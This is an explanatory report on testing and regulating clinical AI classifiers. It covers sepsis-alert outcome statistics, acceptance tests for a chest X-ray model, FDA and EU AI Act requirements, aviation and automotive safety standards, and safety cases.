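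The study compared 5,065 septic patients from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it.

| | Before | Expected afterwards without COMPOSER | Observed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full recommended care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

Boussina and colleagues estimate that COMPOSER reduced mortality by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives. But observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points. The rest of the estimated benefit comes from a statistical model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

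The improvement in care makes a real benefit plausible, but the study was not randomized and had no comparison group from the same months. It didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. It also didn't isolate the effect of the indeterminate label, because the whole system was used for every patient after the launch.

A randomized trial would give a firmer answer, but it would need about 4,100 septic patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%. The two departments would take nearly three years to see that many.

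Studies of staff behavior can require far fewer patients. In the earlier example, deferral raised the radiologist's miss rate from 10% to 21%. A randomized comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting this increase with about 170 abnormal images in each group. If deferral raised the rate only to 12%, the same chance of detection would require about 3,800 in each group. The hospital therefore has to decide how small a decline in care the study should be able to detect.

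### An acceptance table for the X-ray classifier

The table applies the six steps to the chest X-ray classifier, using the illustrative limits from step 1 and assuming 200 images a day, of which 5% are abnormal. The law may require more than the table lists.

| Test | Cases | Pass mark | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | None | The plan states the patients, machines, actions and limits before testing starts | Do not begin |
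| Familiar hospitals | 410 abnormal images | The software clears 13 or fewer | Reject this version |
| New hospital | 410 abnormal images | 13 or fewer | Do not use it at new sites |
| New machine | 410 abnormal images | 13 or fewer | Send that machine's images to radiologists |
| Most recent months | 410 abnormal images | 13 or fewer | Retrain, then test on later images |
| Diseases absent from training | 410 abnormal images for each disease | 13 or fewer for each | Do not clear images automatically |
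| Foreign or unreadable images | 299 of each kind | None cleared | Add a check that rejects them |
| Cleared images at the real prevalence | 773 chosen at random, with panel readings and follow-up | 3 or fewer abnormal | Raise the threshold and repeat with new images |
| Silent trial | About 8,200 consecutive images over six weeks | At least 30% cleared, 13 or fewer of the first 410 abnormal images cleared, and referrals within daily capacity | Repair the fault and run a second trial |
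| Trial with radiologists | About 170 abnormal deferred images in each group | No sign of a rise in misses, and a confidence interval that excludes a rise of 11 points | Change how the software presents deferrals |

The row for diseases absent from training has the harshest consequence because the hospital can't write a rule that sends images of an unknown disease to a radiologist, as it can for images from a new machine.

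## What regulators and safety standards require

A hospital can set its own limits, but the maker has to satisfy a regulator before selling the classifier as a medical device. Official texts for medicine, aviation and road vehicles generally call for makers to define where a product may operate and to monitor its performance after release. Their requirements for the accuracy of the product's confidence estimates are much weaker.

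### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its most detailed advice on AI-enabled medical device software in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a nonbinding draft. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the draft as only a second-tier priority. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that finishing it became a top priority for fiscal 2027, so it was still a draft when that year began in October 2026.

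In Section IX, the FDA asks makers to explain any calibration of the model's output but sets no standard for the result. In Section X, it notes that tools that predict a patient's future may need a calibration analysis, and in Appendix C it lists the calibration plot as one suitable method for continuous risk scores. A maker whose product displays only "normal" or "abnormal" could probably report sensitivity and specificity and omit calibration.

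Section X also describes uncertainty about a device's outputs as important information for reviewers. But the studies it suggests test whether repeated measurements of the same patient agree, so a classifier that labeled the same tuberculosis X-ray "normal" with 99% confidence every time would get a perfect result.

The FDA is more specific about operating conditions. In Sections V and VI.B, it asks the maker to describe the intended users and settings, the compatible machines and the acceptable ways of taking an image. Testing at three or more US sites in different regions may be appropriate, and the maker should check robustness to foreseeable input changes where the risk justifies it. Subgroup results need enough cases for a firm statistical conclusion only if the maker makes a specific claim about a subgroup. If the training data contained few patients with a rare form of a disease, the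 maker should consider disclosing this on the label. But the FDA warns in Appendix B that disclosing a significant risk may not be enough to control it.

The draft contains no general requirement for a device to detect unfamiliar inputs. If the device does filter its inputs, however, the maker should describe the filter and analyze the cases it rejects, because a filter can make a model look better by discarding the hard ones. Appendix C recommends a worst-case calculation that counts every rejected case as an error. Suppose two devices use the same diagnostic model, but device A has the stricter filter:

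| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Rejected by the filter | 30 | 5 |
| Found among the rest | 66 of 70 (94%) | 84 of 95 (88%) |
| Sensitivity if rejections count as misses | 66% | 84% |

A buyer can apply the same calculation to a classifier that abstains when its confidence is low. The worst case is too pessimistic if a specialist promptly examines every patient on whom the classifier abstains, and about right if nobody does.

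#### Monitoring and planned changes

A maker's duties after release depend partly on how the device reached the market. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, which requires showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In Section XI, the FDA states that it generally does not require a performance monitoring plan in these applications, though it may require one for a new type of device (the De Novo route) or as a condition of approval for the riskiest devices. The FDA also acknowledges there that testing before release may not completely control the risks, because patients and equipment change.

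Every maker must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that it learns of. Silent failures can go unreported, because a patient whose cancer the software missed may receive the diagnosis a year later at another hospital, where nobody connects it with the earlier X-ray.

Makers can also get permission in advance to change a model. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance, but it only makes recommendations. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, such a plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely effects. Recalibrating a model to a hospital's disease prevalence could be one such change, but it may not be harmless. In the lung-cancer triage audit, that correction barely changed overall coverage but released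 39% of the patients who died. A plan for recalibration should therefore require a new count of the ill patients the software clears.

The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper in August asking for comments on risk, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards for products built on generative AI, such as the maker's assistant for doctors. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper classifies risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. An assistant that suggests reading material would rank low on both, while one that orders drugs by itself would rank high.

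### An authorized device that rejects inputs

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in April 2018, looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye and gives a result without a doctor's review. It can refer the patient to an eye specialist, recommend another screening in 12 months, or report that the photographs are too poor to use, in which case the operator retakes them, dilating the pupils first if necessary.

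The FDA's public decision summary for De Novo request DEN180001 describes the main evidence, a prospective study at ten US primary care sites. The system detected 173 of 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy (87.4% sensitivity) and correctly cleared 556 of 621 without it (89.5% specificity). Another 33 patients, about 4% of those whose true condition the study could establish, got no usable result. Counting all 33 as missed cases would lower sensitivity to 75%, while counting them all as false alarms would lower specificity to 85%. Both assumptions are harsh, since an unusable result should lead to an eye examination.

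The FDA also set conditions for this type of device, which are now in section 886.1100 of its regulations. The maker must specify its image quality checks, provide training, test how well users perform afterward, and have a protocol for judging which technical changes could affect safety. The conditions don't include calibration, which makes sense for a device that displays no probability.

The quality check protects against bad photographs but doesn't catch an unfamiliar disease in a clear one. To guard against unfamiliar cases, the FDA relied mostly on limits to the device's use. The authorization covered one camera model, and clinics were told not to screen patients with certain eye conditions or previous eye treatment. Staff have to enforce the limits on patients, because a sharp photograph of a treated eye could pass the quality check.

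### Medical devices in the European Union

The EU has two overlapping laws. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, diagnostic devices must be accurate enough for their purpose, and makers must state the limits of that accuracy (Annex I, section 15.1). Article 83 requires makers to collect and analyze data on every device after it goes on sale. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include any AI-enabled medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The X-ray classifier would need such an assessment.

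Under the EU AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the makers set in advance (Article 9). The instructions must state the system's accuracy (Articles 13 and 15) and describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system notice anomalies and unexpected performance. None of these articles requires a confidence score for each answer, a calibration test or an automatic detector of unfamiliar inputs. A maker could satisfy Article 14 by giving staff another way to spot problems.

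Technical standards may eventually fill in these details, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, and this delay was one of the reasons given. The duties now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, and to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as certain biometric systems, from 2 December 2027.

Devices already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A maker that starts selling the classifier in 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version to private clinics without meeting the new duties. It might also postpone a useful redesign to keep the exemption.

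Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's life after release. As written, this is stricter than the FDA's usual practice for 510(k) devices. Makers of medical devices still report most incidents under the device rules, so that they do not have to report the same injury twice.

The arrangement may change again. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and the laws for each sector are supposed to incorporate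 its requirements instead. The revision was still under way in June 2026, when MedTech Europe (2026), an industry association, said it would use the negotiations to press for more coherent treatment of AI.

### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the medical regulators on model confidence. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. The paper is non-binding guidance that sets objectives for companies seeking approval.

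Under Objective EXP-04, the system should indicate how confident it is in its output, based on measurements or on an estimate of its uncertainty. Under the objectives that follow, it should monitor whether this confidence stays within specified limits and whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its developers designed it. The input check covers the range of each measurement and the distribution of the data, and the system should tell users about departures. Developers must also plan which data to record in service and use them for a continuing safety assessment.

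These objectives correspond to much of premises 1 and 2, but an input monitor based on feature distance could formally meet the objective and still miss unseen subtypes, as Su and colleagues' detectors did. The developer has to show that the monitor works on the kinds of departure from the training data that matter.

In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in a consultation document, NPA 2025-07. Aviation falls under Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act applies to it through aviation law. The 2026 amendments increase the number of provisions under which regulators must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing detailed aviation rules.

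### Road vehicles

Three standards address the safety of automated driving. Companies can choose to follow them, or a customer or regulator can insist on it.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, as in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, where the software reported no fault. The standard classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers must show that the known hazardous scenarios carry acceptably low risk, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable too.

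ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar reasoning to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less consensus than a full ISO standard. UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision and is organized around a safety case.

| | Confidence | Operating conditions | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | No specific calibration test | Specify the function and its limits (Clause 5), and find conditions that trigger unsafe behavior (Clause 7) | Monitor vehicles in the field and respond to new hazards (Clause 13) |
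| ISO/PAS 8800 | Uncertainty estimates are one possible safety measure | Derive safety requirements for the AI system, including its inputs (Clause 9) | Monitor and maintain safety in operation (Clause 14) |
| UL 4600 | The developer must argue that machine learning is acceptably safe, with no fixed calibration limit | Define the operational design domain and deal safely with leaving it (Section 8) | Track safety performance indicators and correct the argument when they contradict it (Section 16) |

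All three standards leave the numerical limits largely to the developer. This is reasonable because they cover everything from parking aids to robotaxis, but a buyer can learn little from a statement of compliance about how often the vehicle makes confident mistakes.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It starts with a claim about acceptable risk and breaks that claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. The argument must explain why the narrower claims are enough to establish the main one.

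For the X-ray classifier, the main claim might be that clearing adult outpatients' images without a radiologist creates acceptable risk at one hospital. Calibration on familiar images helps with only part of the argument:

| Narrower claim | Main evidence | Contribution of calibration |
|---|---|---|
| The software stays within the limits on missed disease at familiar hospitals | Misses counted on fresh cases | An estimate of how many misses to expect |
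| It detects images outside its intended use | Tests with other machines and body parts | None |
| It sends cases of an unseen disease to a radiologist | Tests with diseases held out of training | None |
| Deferred patients get a proper reading | A trial with radiologists | None |
| Staff notice when performance falls | A monitoring plan with a known detection rate | A baseline for comparison |

In the earlier example, the software clears 5,000 images, and the stricter of the hospital's two limits allows 25 misses. If the predicted risk among the cleared images averages 0.8% and is calibrated, the software misses about 40. Calibration therefore provides useful evidence, in this case against deployment.

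The maker's original argument is a small safety case whose second and third premises lack evidence. Writing out the full structure makes such gaps easier to see and gives critics specific claims to challenge. UL 4600 therefore requires an independent assessment of the safety case.

A safety case can still become a way of defending a decision already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had omitted the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The people preparing it had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A maker could repeat this mistake with a model that has performed well for years at familiar hospitals.

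### Whether the rules ask too little or too much

Critics who want stronger oversight have focused on what happens after release. In a 2025 study of the FDA's database of adverse events, Boris Babic and colleagues concluded that the current reporting system is inadequate for AI devices. The database depends on people noticing that a device contributed to harm, but a gradual loss of accuracy may produce no single event to report. Kelly's proposed contract for clinical AI addresses uncertainty more directly, with promises about calibration and deferral.

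Industry groups worry about duplication and delay. McCarty (2025) reports in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two large trade associations told the FDA that its draft partly repeated existing guidance. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. MedTech Europe objects to keeping medical devices under two parallel sets of requirements.

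Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues against both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

These groups have a commercial interest in lighter rules, but delay can also harm patients. In the later Thai eye-screening study, the system's detection rate for sight-threatening cases was 6.6 percentage points higher than the specialists'. If that difference held in routine use, a year's delay in a program with 1,000 such cases would leave about 66 more of them undetected.

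The time and money needed to get better evidence on uncertainty vary greatly, however. A maker that has already tested its model can report each hospital separately, count rejected cases as errors and document what every output triggers, all at little expense. Delay would be a weak objection to requiring these steps. But collecting 410 abnormal images for each of several rare diseases could take years. For those diseases, a regulator could allow the classifier onto the market on the condition that a radiologist reads every image until the evidence exists. Patients would get some benefit in the meantime, and the maker would have a reason to collect the missing cases.
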